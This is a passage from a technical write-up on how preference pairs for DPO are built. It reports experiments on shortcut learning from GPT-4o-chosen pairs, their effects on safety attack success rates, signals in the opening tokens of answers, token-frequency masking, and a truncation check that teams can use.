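For the last two rows, a reward model chose the best and worst answers. In a parallel experiment on general prompts, these ways of building pairs barely changed average benchmark scores, so a team that looked only at those scores would have missed the risk.

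With the GPT-4o pairs, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy learned superficial differences instead of safety. They tried to find out which differences by using pairs that combined a human-chosen answer with the policy's own answer. None of the features they tested explains the problem by itself. The attack success rate was 51% at first, 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting artefacts and 53% after they matched relevance to the prompt.

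The labels may explain the GPT-4o pairs' worse safety results as much as the shortcut does. The 11-model pairs also combine answers from different models, yet training on them gave much safer results. Because GPT-4o's answer is always labeled as chosen, the policy's own answer counts as worse even when it is a proper refusal, which could teach the policy to refuse less often. Using a reward model to label the same GPT-4o and policy answers would help separate these explanations.

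Cai's pairs could allow the same shortcut, since GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer and none of the rejected ones. But a policy can't pass unit tests just by imitating GPT-4o's style, so the shortcut is a less likely explanation for those gains. For chat, developers can at least limit the obvious cues. *Olmo 3* describes filtering chat pairs for its instruction-following model so that the two answers differ in length by no more than 100 tokens.

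### Signals in the first tokens

A policy may also learn mostly from how the answers begin. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both answers in each pair to the same fraction of their length and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the shortened pairs with DPO. The model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score started at 21.5.

| Part of each answer kept | All | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
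|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after DPO | 24.9 | 25.2 | 24.9 | 23.5 | 21.1 |

The first 40% of each answer was enough to reproduce the full gain, which was only about 3.4 points. Reward models gave similar results, including on answers written by people, so the effect isn't specific to text from language models. However, overall accuracy can hide large changes in individual categories. With one dataset, keeping only the first 40% left a reward model's overall accuracy at about 76%, but its accuracy fell from 81% to 70% on chat and rose from 70% to 81% on reasoning.

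These results don't show that the opening words contain all the useful information. Cutting both answers by the same proportion preserves their relative lengths, so a policy or reward model could still use length as a cue. The rest of an answer may also repeat what the beginning reveals. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated answers may improve scores without bringing a model closer to what people want.

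The preference signal can vary with token frequency as well as position. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a reward model still matched human labels 61.4% of the time after the researchers removed the most frequent tokens. The less frequent tokens carried more of the preference signal than the frequent ones. This is consistent with the benefit of shuffled code, where vocabulary helped even without order.

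A team can check where its training signal comes from by truncating the rejected answers. The preference loss should use chosen answers cut to match, so that length doesn't reveal the label. A separate SFT term, identical across runs, should use the complete chosen answers so that the policy still learns how to finish an answer. If scores on checkable problems hold up when the cut removes the mistake from the rejected answers, the policy probably isn't learning to correct that mistake.
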